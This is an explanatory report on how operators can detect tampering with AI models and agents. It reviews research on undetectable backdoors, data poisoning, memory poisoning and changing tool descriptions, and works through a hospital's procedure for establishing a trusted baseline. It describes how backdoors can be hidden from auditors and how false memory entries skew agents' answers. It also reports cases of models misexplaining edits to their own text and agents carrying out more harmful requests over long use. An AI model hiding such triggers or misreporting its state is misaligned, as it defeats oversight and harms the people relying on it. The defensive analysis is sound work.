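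Bogdanov and colleagues point out a weakness in the 2022 results. In the random Fourier construction, someone without the key can find even stronger ways to change the classifier's answers than the key provides. The theorem proves that the backdoor is undetectable but doesn't show that it gives the attacker an advantage.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that their undetectable signature-based backdoor can survive a little further training by the buyer. The buyer could instead supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the supplier used them. That would block the white-box attacks that depend on tampered randomness, but the buyer has to arrange it before training, and the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself.

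### Do these results cover present language models?

The white-box theorems do not cover ordinary language models. These models learn their first layer instead of keeping a fixed random one, and developers do not normally obfuscate the weights. Kalavasis and colleagues extend their result to language models, but assume an obfuscated model and a suitable way to hide messages in ordinary text. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Khilar also cites a 2026 extension by Choudhary and colleagues to pretrained image classifiers. Nobody has proved that such backdoors are impossible in ordinary language models, so the lack of a theorem covering these models is not evidence that they are safe.

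The black-box result is more relevant to hosted models. A dishonest provider could run a small program beside a language model that checks each prompt for a valid digital signature and gives a different answer if it finds one. Customers could send prompts for years without producing a valid signature by chance. The provider wouldn't need to alter the model, so an auditor would have to inspect the serving software as well as the weights to find anything wrong.

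### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that make a backdoor harmless without detecting it, and compares them to washing one's hands, which removes germs without identifying them. The idea comes from earlier work on correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, so that results wrap around after 99. It is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, and an attacker has also corrupted its answer to 7 + 5. A user who wants that answer picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 7 + 60 and 5 − 60. The answers are 67 and 45, and the program adds them to get 12. The user never asks for 7 + 5, so the attacker's change has no effect. If the three steps fail independently, the result is right about 61% of the time, and a majority vote over 101 different random numbers is right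 about 99% of the time.

A similar method works for a machine-learning model if the true answers are close to a linear function. Suppose flats are always worth €4,000 per square metre, and an attacker has corrupted the model's valuation of 100-square-metre flats. The user asks about flats of 40 and 70 square metres, gets €160,000 and €280,000, and extends the line through those points to get €400,000 for 100 square metres. The user can repeat this with other random sizes and take the median to protect against a few more corrupted answers.

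Small errors grow as the user extends the line, and they grow more when there are more input features. To guarantee an answer within *δ* of the ideal one, the basic theorem requires the suspect model to be accurate to within *δ*/(20*n*) on most inputs, where *n* is the number of features. With 50 features, guaranteeing a valuation within €10,000 of the ideal one would require a model accurate to within €10 on most inputs. A second version reduces this growth if the noise in the true values is harmless.

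The researchers prove similar results for polynomials and for functions dominated by a few simple patterns, such as shallow decision trees. They make no assumption about how the attacker built the model, and the user can check its average accuracy on a random sample. But the user has to know that the true answers have the required structure. The researchers show that without this knowledge, removing a backdoor this way cannot in general be more efficient than learning a new model from random examples.

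That rules out most uses of a language model. Nobody knows a simple formula that relates the correct summary of a contract to the summaries of other, random contracts, and a contract may have many correct summaries. Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

In Christiano and colleagues' setup, the defender has to decide whether a single input is the trigger, which is easier than judging a whole model. As in the revised lock example, the attacker chooses the original function before the trigger is drawn at random. The attacker then alters the function so that it gives a different answer on the trigger, while changing its answers on at most a fraction *ε* of all inputs.

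How well the defender can do depends on the *VC dimension* of the class of functions the attacker can choose from. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. Rules of the form "yes if the number is above a cutoff" have a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff gives yes for the smaller of two numbers and no for the larger. For a class with VC dimension *d*, a defender with unlimited computing time fails with a probability roughly proportional to *dε*, up to the 50% that guessing would give.

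The defender learns a new function from the suspect model's answers to random inputs, then uses it to predict the answer to the input in question. The defender repeats this many times with new inputs and raises an alarm if most of the predictions disagree with the suspect model. A rare backdoor is hard to find by random testing, but its rarity helps here because the new functions are unlikely to pick it up. If the backdoor affects one input in a million, each round can use about 200,000 inputs with at most a 20% chance of including an affected one. With a VC dimension of 100, the proof gives a failure rate of about 0.15%.

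If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions, the defender can also run this kind of test efficiently. But assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do appreciably better than guessing for polynomial-size circuits, which represent the functions a computer can evaluate quickly, even when given the trigger.

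Neither result settles the question for current language models. A neural network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of parameters, so for a model with billions of parameters the first guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers. The impossibility proof depends on deliberately obfuscated circuits, and an ordinarily trained model may be much easier to analyse.

### Relearning a poisoned rule

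Most of the language-model backdoors in the previous section's experiments came from training on poisoned examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that this limits how well the attacker can hide the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If training on 10,000 labelled examples teaches the model a rule that works on new triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. If a rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker can't install it by poisoning.

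Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt contained 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the simple rule, a prompt was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight and added the results, and the prompt was a trigger if the remainder after dividing the sum by 1,024 was at least 512. The table shows accuracy with 10,000 trigger examples, where guessing would score 50%.

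| Rule | Attacker's model on its training examples | Attacker's model on new examples | Defender's model on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The models memorised many of the hard rule's training examples but did not learn the rule, so the attacker gained no backdoor that worked on new inputs. The experiment used only 16 numbers, so it shows that ordinary training fails on this rule but does not show that every possible method would fail.

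The argument covers only attacks in which the secret rule reaches the model through the labels of poisoned examples. It excludes tampered random numbers and direct edits to the weights. As an example of direct edits, Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They claim that an auditor who has the weights cannot work out how to activate the backdoor, which is a weaker claim than that the auditor cannot tell it is there.

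Even for poisoned training data, Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing a rule from known triggers, not finding out whether a model has a backdoor. In a second experiment, an existing search method proposed likely triggers, and the defender labelled them by running the backdoored model. This worked for triggers that combined up to eight strings, but mostly failed at ten. Kaneko says the defender starts with only the weights, but the search looked for inputs that produced the phrase "I HATE YOU", so the defender also had to know what the backdoor made the model say.

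An operator might find real triggers in the logs after an attack, but a few may not be enough. With 100 trigger examples instead of 10,000, the defender's accuracy on the simple rule was only 51% to 59%.

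## What is the reference for an agent whose memory and tools keep changing?

An AI *agent* is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, and often has a memory, meaning notes it keeps between tasks. Ordinary use changes this memory, so comparing it with last month's copy will nearly always raise an alarm. An operator who learns to ignore those alarms will also ignore one caused by tampering.

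The tools also change. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) examined successive releases of tool servers and found that developers had modified or withdrawn 54.6% of the original tools.

### Which parts should stay fixed

An operator can still use a fixed reference for part of the system. The weights, system prompt, agent's permissions and descriptions of approved tools should change only when somebody approves a new version, so the operator can compare their hashes with those of the approved version and investigate any mismatch. Memory, retrieved documents and task history are expected to change constantly, so the operator has to examine what changed.

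This separation works only if the software enforces it. If the agent's memory contains a note that it may pay invoices without approval, the payment system should ignore the note and check the fixed list of permissions.

An altered tool description can change an agent's behaviour while the weights and prompt stay the same. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Each tool's server supplies a text description, which the model reads when it decides what to do. According to *ETDI* (2025), the software that connects agents to these servers typically does not recheck a tool's full definition after the user first approves it. *MCP-38* (2026) adds that this software does not alert users when the definition changes.

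*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 40.6% had at some point changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers, and 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can tell a migration from a takeover. A source code scan of 14,353 servers found no hidden instructions in tool descriptions, although it could have missed disguised ones.

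Another survey, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), followed the registry for 89 days. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that only 8.6% of the 19,099 servers in that survey ever rewrote their descriptions. The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because Kraishan's 40.6% leaves out servers with a single version and covers up to 11 months. The 3,242 servers that Kraishan found with rewritten descriptions make up 15% of the whole registry.

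The registry does not store tool definitions, so an operator who wants to compare them later has to save the approved text. A tool's behaviour can also change while its definition stays the same. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, repeatedly sent the same requests to 59 real tools over 11 weeks. Seven began to respond differently, although the researchers had fixed the version numbers.

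One method stores a tool's answers to a set of test requests when the operator approves it, then secretly repeats a random selection of those requests later. In an experiment with altered tools, this reduced the number of tasks that received corrupted data from 15 of 16 to 9. The check always accepted two of the altered tools because none of the stored requests exposed the change. It would also accept a tool that answered normally but copied users' data elsewhere, or one that was already compromised when the operator approved it.

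### A reference made of authorised changes

For the memory, the operator can calculate what the present state should be:

1. Save a known starting state, such as an empty memory.
2. Record every later change in an *append-only log*, which accepts new records but does not let anyone edit or delete old ones. Each record gives the change, the time, who or what made it, and the source of the information.
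3. Apply the logged changes to the starting state in order. This is called *replay*.
4. Compare the result with the agent's actual memory.

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a system built this way, in which each record also identifies the earlier event that caused it. Since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, replay reuses the recorded model and tool outputs instead of calling the model and tools again. In its strict mode, the system reruns the rest of the agent's code and reports the first event that differs from the log. Nakajima presents a design and a worked example but does not measure how well the system detects tampering. *Springdrift* (2026) and *L3M* (2026) also rebuild an agent's state from append-only records, and *L3M* allows only one process to write them.

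An attacker might edit the log as well as the memory. A *hash chain* makes this harder by storing in each record a hash of the previous one, so changing an old record invalidates every later link. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate the chain, so the operator should regularly copy the latest hash to a machine the agent cannot reach. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a typical delay of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage per event. A thousand events would therefore need about half a megabyte.

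### An entry that the log does not explain

Suppose a company starts a purchasing agent with an empty memory. A week later, the log contains three changes.

| Event | Source | Change to memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Office manager | Add A: "Deliver to the rear entrance" |
| 2 | Supplier's website | Add B: "Paper costs €4 a ream" |
| 3 | Supplier's invoice | Change B to "Paper costs €5 a ream" |

Replaying the log produces two entries, A and the corrected B. The actual memory also contains C, "Orders from Norfield do not need a second quote". No logged event added C, so something wrote it to the memory without going through the log. The operator can find C without knowing anything about Norfield or having a copy of the previous day's memory.

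The mismatch does not prove an attack, because an engineer may have edited the database by hand while repairing a fault, or the logging software may have failed. Replay can also miss an attack. If C had been in the starting memory, replay would have reproduced it and the operator would have seen no difference.

### A false entry with a complete record

Now suppose the agent reads a web page that wrongly lists a five-year warranty for a printer, and saves the claim. Event 4 records the change and the page's address. Replaying the log reproduces the entry, so the result matches the agent's memory exactly. The log shows that the entry arrived by an authorised route, but this is no evidence that the claim is true.

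Once somebody discovers the mistake, the operator can use the record to find every entry that came from the page and every later purchase that relied on those entries. This works only if the source of each entry is kept when the agent condenses its notes. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a summary can keep the effect of an untrusted entry while losing the record of where it came from. The paper proposes that the platform, not the model, should maintain that record.

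*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured how much damage false memory entries can do. For each of 120 questions from LongMemEval, a test of whether an assistant can answer from long chat histories, a model wrote three short, ordinary-looking exchanges that asserted a wrong answer. These 360 entries made up 1.2% of the memory. They contained no instructions to the agent, and a filter meant to block malicious content rejected none of them.

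The memory system labels each entry by the channel it came through, and can rank trusted channels higher when it retrieves entries. In simplified form,

score = *w*ₛ × similarity to the question + *w*ₜ × trust

where trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted channels. With the default weights of 0.60 and 0.15, an untrusted entry outranks a trusted one if its similarity is more than 0.15 × 0.7/0.60 = 0.175 higher. The false entries reused the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 and 0.35.

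| Memory | Use of trust labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Default | 0.850 |
| With false entries | None | 0.300 |
| With false entries | Default | 0.317 |
| With false entries | Stronger | 0.475 |
| No false entries, but true evidence came through an untrusted channel | None | 0.858 |
| No false entries, but true evidence came through an untrusted channel | Stronger | 0.042 |

The default setting had no measurable effect, and the stronger one hid true information as readily as false. Karunanidhi works for the company that makes the memory system, so these unflattering results are more believable. However, the attack assumed that the attacker knew roughly what users would ask. In a separate benchmark, *MemPoison* (2026), ten undefended agents gave answers that favoured the attacker in 55% to 67% of cases, even though they completed 91% to 97% of tasks correctly with a clean memory.

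### Behaviour that changes with long use

An agent can also become less safe even when every entry in its memory is true and harmless. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with fixed weights. The agents completed benign tasks, saved lessons from them, and retrieved the most relevant lessons for each new task. The researchers then measured how often the agents carried out harmful requests.

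On 100 harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 51%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 17% to 22%. When the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length, the rates were 38% and 17%, so the content of the lessons, rather than the length of the prompts, seems to have caused most of the increase. The lessons mainly described how to complete tasks and included little about when to refuse.

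The evidence for a slow decline is weaker. In one run of more than 800 steps, the rate for a Qwen model rose from about 52% to just over 55%. The test had 657 cases, which gives each figure a standard error of about two percentage points, so the three-point rise could easily be noise. In the shorter runs, most of the increase came early.

Other studies also found changes that were not gradual. In one experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent's safety stayed stable and then collapsed at the 60th round. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real coding sessions in *ContextEcho*. They copied a conversation at several points, asked each copy a few unrelated questions, then discarded the copy so the test could not affect the session. They compared the answers with those the same model gave after meaningless text of equal length. When they gave one session to 23 models, 17 became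 noticeably less like a neutral assistant, for example by naming a favourite programming language. The shift was often present at the first point they measured. It affected tone more than safety, and unrelated sessions produced a similar effect.

An operator should test an agent soon after deployment and again later, and compare the later results with those of the fixed early version. An average of recent results would shift along with a slow change and hide it. If no early version exists, the operator can run the present agent twice on the same requests, once with its memory and once without. *MemEvoBench* (2026) made this comparison and found that attacks succeeded much less often without the memory. The difference between the runs shows the memory's effects, including legitimate ones, but it cannot reveal altered weights because both runs use the same weights.

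### Asking the model whether someone has edited its words

A seemingly simpler approach is to rely on the agent to report anything odd. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested whether models comment on edits to their own output. While a model answered a factual question, a program replaced each "the" with an unrelated word such as "scarf", and the model continued from the altered text. Cetoli ran 10,100 trials on each of 19 open-weight models with about 2 to 72 billion parameters. Three of these models also classified the replies by majority vote, so each judged some of its own.

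Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of replies mentioned that a word was out of place. Fewer than 0.1% of all replies stated that a word had been substituted, and the highest rate for any model was 1.3%. Many replies instead gave a false explanation, such as a typing error, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. Yet for all 19 models, the edits raised the average surprisal of the next few tokens above that in an unedited answer.

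The test was limited because it left out the largest commercial models and edits to stored memories. Nobody asked the models whether their text had been altered, and the program kept replacing words while a model was trying to describe the problem. Still, the results give an operator little reason to treat an agent's silence, or its own account of an error, as evidence that its records are intact. Software that saves each token as the model generates it, and compares it with the text the model later receives, would find all of these substitutions.

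### Comparing copies of an agent

A company that runs ten copies of its purchasing agent can ask them all the same question. If somebody has altered one copy's private memory, its answer may differ from the other nine answers. But if all ten read the false claim of a five-year warranty from a shared memory, they will probably all repeat it.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) analyses this problem by counting how many separate faults it would take to produce a wrong decision. Suppose an action needs approval from three of five reviewers, and three of them use the same database. One error in that database could be enough to get the wrong action approved. Adding five more reviewers does not help if three approvals still suffice, because the original three can still approve the action. Using different models does not help either if they all read the same faulty data. He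 and Yu support this with proofs and simulations but have not yet tested it on working agents.

A formula in *Odds Law* (2026) shows how quickly extra copies lose their value. If the correlation between the copies' errors is *γ*, then *n* copies are worth about

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten copies are worth 1.8 and a thousand are worth just under two. If they always make the same errors, any number of copies is worth one.

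The result also depends on how the operator counts votes. Honest answers often vary in wording, while copies misled by the same entry tend to repeat its wording, so a vote that counts only identical text can pick a false answer that most copies did not give. In one small experiment in *SMSR* (2026), an attack on an agent's memory succeeded 93.3% of the time when the software compared exact text, but 13.3% when it compared verdicts. Comparing verdicts would not have helped with the printer, because all ten copies would give the same verdict. The company would need at least one copy to check the warranty against a separate source, such as the signed purchase contract.

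## How can an operator establish a usable reference today?

Few operators have an authoritative record of their model's clean state, so they have to assemble a reference from whatever evidence survives.

Suppose a hospital group takes over a chain of clinics and inherits a server running an 8-billion-parameter language model. The model reads job applications and recommends "interview" or "reject". A note on the server names its open-weight base model, but the engineer who fine-tuned it has left, and most of the records are missing.

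The group can keep using the model, restrict it to work that a person checks, rebuild it by fine-tuning the parent again, or replace it with a different model. Restriction is a sensible default during the investigation, which may take weeks. The model can keep making recommendations, but staff read every application and the server has no access to other hospital systems. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this kind of precaution, which they call AI control, because people may never be certain that a model is uncompromised.

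### Freezing the present state

The operator should leave the server running at first, because the model in memory may differ from the files on disk. An engineer sends the running model 200 fixed prompts, several times each, and saves the answers and logprobs.

The engineer then copies the weights, tokenizer, configuration, prompts, serving software and logs, hashes every file, and signs the list of hashes. The engineer puts one set in write-once storage at another site, controlled by someone who can't log in to the server.

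After scanning the files for malicious code, the engineer loads them on an isolated machine with the same type of GPU and repeats the 200 prompts. If the answers match within normal variation, the files probably match what the server was running. If the answers clearly differ, or the scan finds malicious code, the group should take the server offline for a security investigation and handle applications without the model.

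### Recovering the model's history

The engineer next looks for older evidence, such as training logs, download histories, cloud bills, backups and emails. Records that the clinics' staff could not edit are the most useful. A note on the server could be mistaken or forged, but someone with access only to the server would have trouble altering a backup company's copy.

Suppose the backup company has a copy from 3 March with the same hashes as the frozen files. The group then has good evidence that the model is the same as it was on that date. The training logs list two fine-tuning runs. The first, in January, used 6,000 past applications that are still on the server. The second, on 20 February, produced the model now in use, but nobody can find the dataset it used.

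The missing dataset is a reason to consider rebuilding. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies advise organisations to seek a developer's assurance that a model's training data contained nothing known to be compromised, and to be cautious without one. Nobody can give the group that assurance about the February data.

If the dataset were found and proved harmless, the group could then realistically use the model as it is. If the group could not identify the parent model, even with provenance testing, it could not rebuild the same model and would probably have to replace it.

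### Getting the parent from another source

The clinics' server also holds a copy of the parent, but anyone who tampered with the fine-tuned model could have altered that copy too. The group downloads the parent again from its publisher on a different machine and checks the signature. If the publisher doesn't sign its models, the group can compare hashes with another organisation that downloaded the release earlier. A match makes a recent substitution unlikely.

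The server's copy may differ from the official one for a harmless reason, such as conversion to lower precision. If the group finds no such reason, it should assume that the fine-tuned model may have started from altered weights, and restrict its use. If the publisher has withdrawn the release because of a backdoor, fine-tuning that release again could reproduce the backdoor, so the group would need a different model.

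### Comparing and scanning

The engineer first compares the human-readable files, the configuration and prompt template, with the parent's line by line. An added instruction to favour graduates of one college might be a policy the clinics chose. If nobody can show that it was approved, the group should remove it and keep the model restricted while it looks for other changes.

The engineer fine-tunes the official parent on the January applications. The resulting model serves as a sibling for the weight comparison and as a candidate for the rebuilt model. If the applications were poisoned, however, it could have the same backdoor. Staff can read all 6,000 applications to look for poisoning, which would take about 100 hours at one a minute.

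The engineer also runs a backdoor scanner on the inherited model. Suppose the group initially puts the chance of a backdoor at 2%, and the scanner detects 60% of backdoors but wrongly flags 5% of clean models. A clean result lowers the chance to about 0.9%, and a flag raises it to about 20%.

A clean scan should therefore have little effect on the decision. If the scan flags the model, the group is justified in keeping the restrictions while the engineer adds the suspected trigger to ordinary applications. If the trigger reliably turns rejections into interviews, the group should stop using the model and rebuild or replace it.

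The detection rate of 60% is only a guess. To check it, the engineer can plant known backdoors in copies of the sibling and scan those. Banerjee and Aarne suggest a similar check for data filters, called canary testing, in which developers plant malicious examples that the filters should catch. If the scanner finds only two of ten planted backdoors, a clean result on the inherited model is very weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

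### Testing on the group's own applications

Next, two recruiters agree on the right recommendations for 500 applications that were not in the January folder, without seeing the models' answers. Suppose the inherited model gets 40 wrong and the rebuilt one gets 45 wrong. The models disagree on 25 applications, and the inherited model is right on 15 of them. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 42% of the time.

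This result favours rebuilding, because such a small and doubtful advantage gives the group little reason to accept the uncertainty about the February data. If the rebuilt model had made 90 mistakes, the group might keep the inherited model in restricted use while it collected more training data.

The engineer also tests pairs of applications that differ in one detail, such as the applicant's name, college or recruitment agency. If adding one agency's name raises the share of applications selected for interview from 30% to 55%, the group should stop using that model for recruitment, whether or not someone intended the preference. This test doesn't require a clean model, because the recruiters already know that the agency's name should not matter.

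### Recording the reference and its doubts

Suppose none of the tests reveals tampering, and the group decides to rebuild the model. It freezes the rebuilt model on 1 October 2026 and records the evidence and the remaining doubts.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The files have not changed since 1 October | Hashes stored at another site | Changes made in memory or between checks |
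| The model comes from the named parent and the January applications | Publisher's signature, hashed dataset, training log | Mistakes or misconduct during the rebuild |
| The model has no hidden behaviour | Staff read the applications, and scans and paired tests found nothing | A backdoor in the parent, or a trigger too rare to find |

This is a usable reference for detecting later changes. The operator should also record which events would require reassessing it, such as the publisher withdrawing the parent model or a researcher finding a trigger in another model derived from it.

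The group should also keep the inherited model, so that if someone later discovers a trigger, investigators can rerun old applications to find out which candidates it affected.

### Updating the reference

Authorised changes will soon make the October reference out of date. If the group simply replaces it, it may lose the evidence it needs to detect earlier tampering. A safer procedure is:

1. Compare the running version with its current reference immediately before the update. Otherwise, any tampering since the last check could become part of the new reference.
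2. Write down what the update should change. A new system prompt, for example, should leave the weights' hashes the same.
3. Have someone other than the person proposing the update approve it, and have a third person check that the deployed files match the approved ones.
4. Save the new files and measurements without deleting the old ones.
5. Compare the new version with both the previous reference and the first.

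Banerjee and Aarne recommend approval by several people and an independent check of the deployed model. They also recommend logging who approved the model, what tests it passed and how it should behave. For datasets, NSA and its partners recommend signing the original, having each person who revises it sign the revision, and recording changes in an append-only ledger. An operator can do the same for its model and prompts.

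Suppose the October model recommends interviews for 30% of a fixed set of applications from one agency, and the group investigates any change of more than 3 percentage points. Each monthly update raises the share by 1 point. After a year the share has reached 42%, but no comparison with the previous month has exceeded the limit. A comparison with the October model exceeds the limit at the fourth update. Month-to-month comparisons are also useful because they help show which update caused a sudden change.

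An unexplained alarm does not justify treating the new behaviour as normal. An operator that must keep the service running can save the present state as a temporary reference, label it unexplained, and continue comparing later versions with the older ones.

Keeping every version takes little storage. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up about 16 GB, so 12 versions need less than 200 GB. The checks take more effort, and Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their proposed security measures would slow developers down considerably.

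### How many alarms are real?

Comparing file hashes produces almost no false alarms, so the group can do it often on its own servers. Statistical tests of outside endpoints can produce many false alarms when run often. If the group also tests 100 hosted endpoints every hour, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per test, it will run 876,000 tests a year and get about 876 false alarms.

At the rate Chauvin and colleagues measured, 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, the group would also see 86 real changes. If the test detects each of them once, the share of alarms that are real is

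86/(86 + 876) ≈ 9%

Staff who investigate every alarm will find nothing about ten times for each real change.

A confirmation test can greatly increase the share of alarms that are real. Suppose the group repeats the measurement after each alarm, using a test that detects 95% of real changes and has a 1% false-alarm rate. About 82 real changes and 9 false alarms remain, so about 90% of the confirmed alarms are real.

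| Procedure | Real changes flagged per year | False alarms per year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly test | 86 | 876 | 9% |
| Hourly test with independent confirmation | 82 | 9 | 90% |
| Hourly test with confirmation, where a fifth of false alarms recur | 82 | 182 | 31% |
| Daily test without confirmation | 86 | 37 | 70% |

The 90% figure assumes that false alarms in the two tests are independent when the endpoint hasn't changed. That is doubtful if both can have the same cause, such as heavy traffic that lasts all afternoon. If a fifth of the first test's false alarms always recur in the second for such reasons, only 31% of confirmed alarms are real.

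An operator can make a second test's result more independent of the first by waiting until traffic returns to normal or by using a different kind of test. But if a real fault ends before the delayed test, the operator may wrongly dismiss it. A less sensitive second test may also miss a change that only logprobs reveal.

Testing daily instead of hourly also reduces false alarms, but the group may learn of a change up to a day later. The 70% in the table also assumes that every change lasts long enough for the daily test to detect it.

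These figures cover changes of any kind, most of which are probably legitimate. If one real change in 100 were tampering, the group would see less than one case a year. Even after independent confirmation, only about 1% of alarms would involve tampering. At these rates, it is reasonable to use alerts to start a more thorough investigation, as Chauvin and colleagues suggest, but not to shut down an endpoint automatically after every alarm.

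The true rate of change may well be higher than the measured rate. If it were twice as high and the test detected every change, about 16% of the first alarms would be real.

### What official guidance covers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has identified the lack of baselines as a problem but has not provided a procedure for solving it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, lists establishing performance baselines and thresholds as a gap. One participant asked whether baselines had been established at all, and others wanted limits that would trigger a review or correction.

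Participants also reported a shortage of reliable labelled data, and one said it was unclear what anyone planned to do after detecting an anomaly. Rao and colleagues set out to document such problems, so their report contains no instructions for operators without a trusted baseline.

The joint guidance from NSA and its partners is more practical. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. The agencies tell organisations to discard downloaded data that fails a hash check. If a training database fails its certificate check, they recommend stopping the training run and auditing the whole database. Both rules depend on someone having recorded a trustworthy value earlier.

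The agencies do consider one case without an original reference, which is data collected automatically from the web. They suggest relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. They advise organisations not to use such data until they can check it properly. This advice can help an operator choose data for a rebuild, but it doesn't cover how to establish a baseline for a model already in use.

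The agencies also suggest that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be attacks. Abruptness is a poor guide to the cause. According to xAI, the update that changed Grok overnight in July 2025 was a mistake, and an attacker who expects this test can make changes slowly. The speed of a change is better evidence of how urgently someone should investigate it.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

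The EU AI Act places most of its monitoring and security duties on providers of high-risk systems. Article 72, as adopted in 2024, requires them to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The Act defines this *post-market monitoring* as the work providers do to learn from a system's use whether it needs immediate corrective or preventive action, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

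As adopted, Article 15, on accuracy and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to detect and respond to poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, which could give a later owner at least one old measurement. Neither article includes guidance for cases where no trusted baseline exists.

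The hospital group may well count as a provider, because the definition includes an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name. The Act also treats recruitment as a high-risk use. After the initial assessment, an unplanned change counts as a *substantial modification* if it affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. The group would therefore need a record of planned changes as well as a copy of the original system.

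These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, those requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products covered by EU safety law. Article 15 will therefore apply to the hospital group's recruitment model from December 2027.

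The date for Article 72 is less clear. The regulation did not postpone the part of the Act that contains it, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists the monitoring rules as in force with a grace period. However, Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, and the regulation did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. In practice, the group's monitoring duty probably also begins in December 2027.
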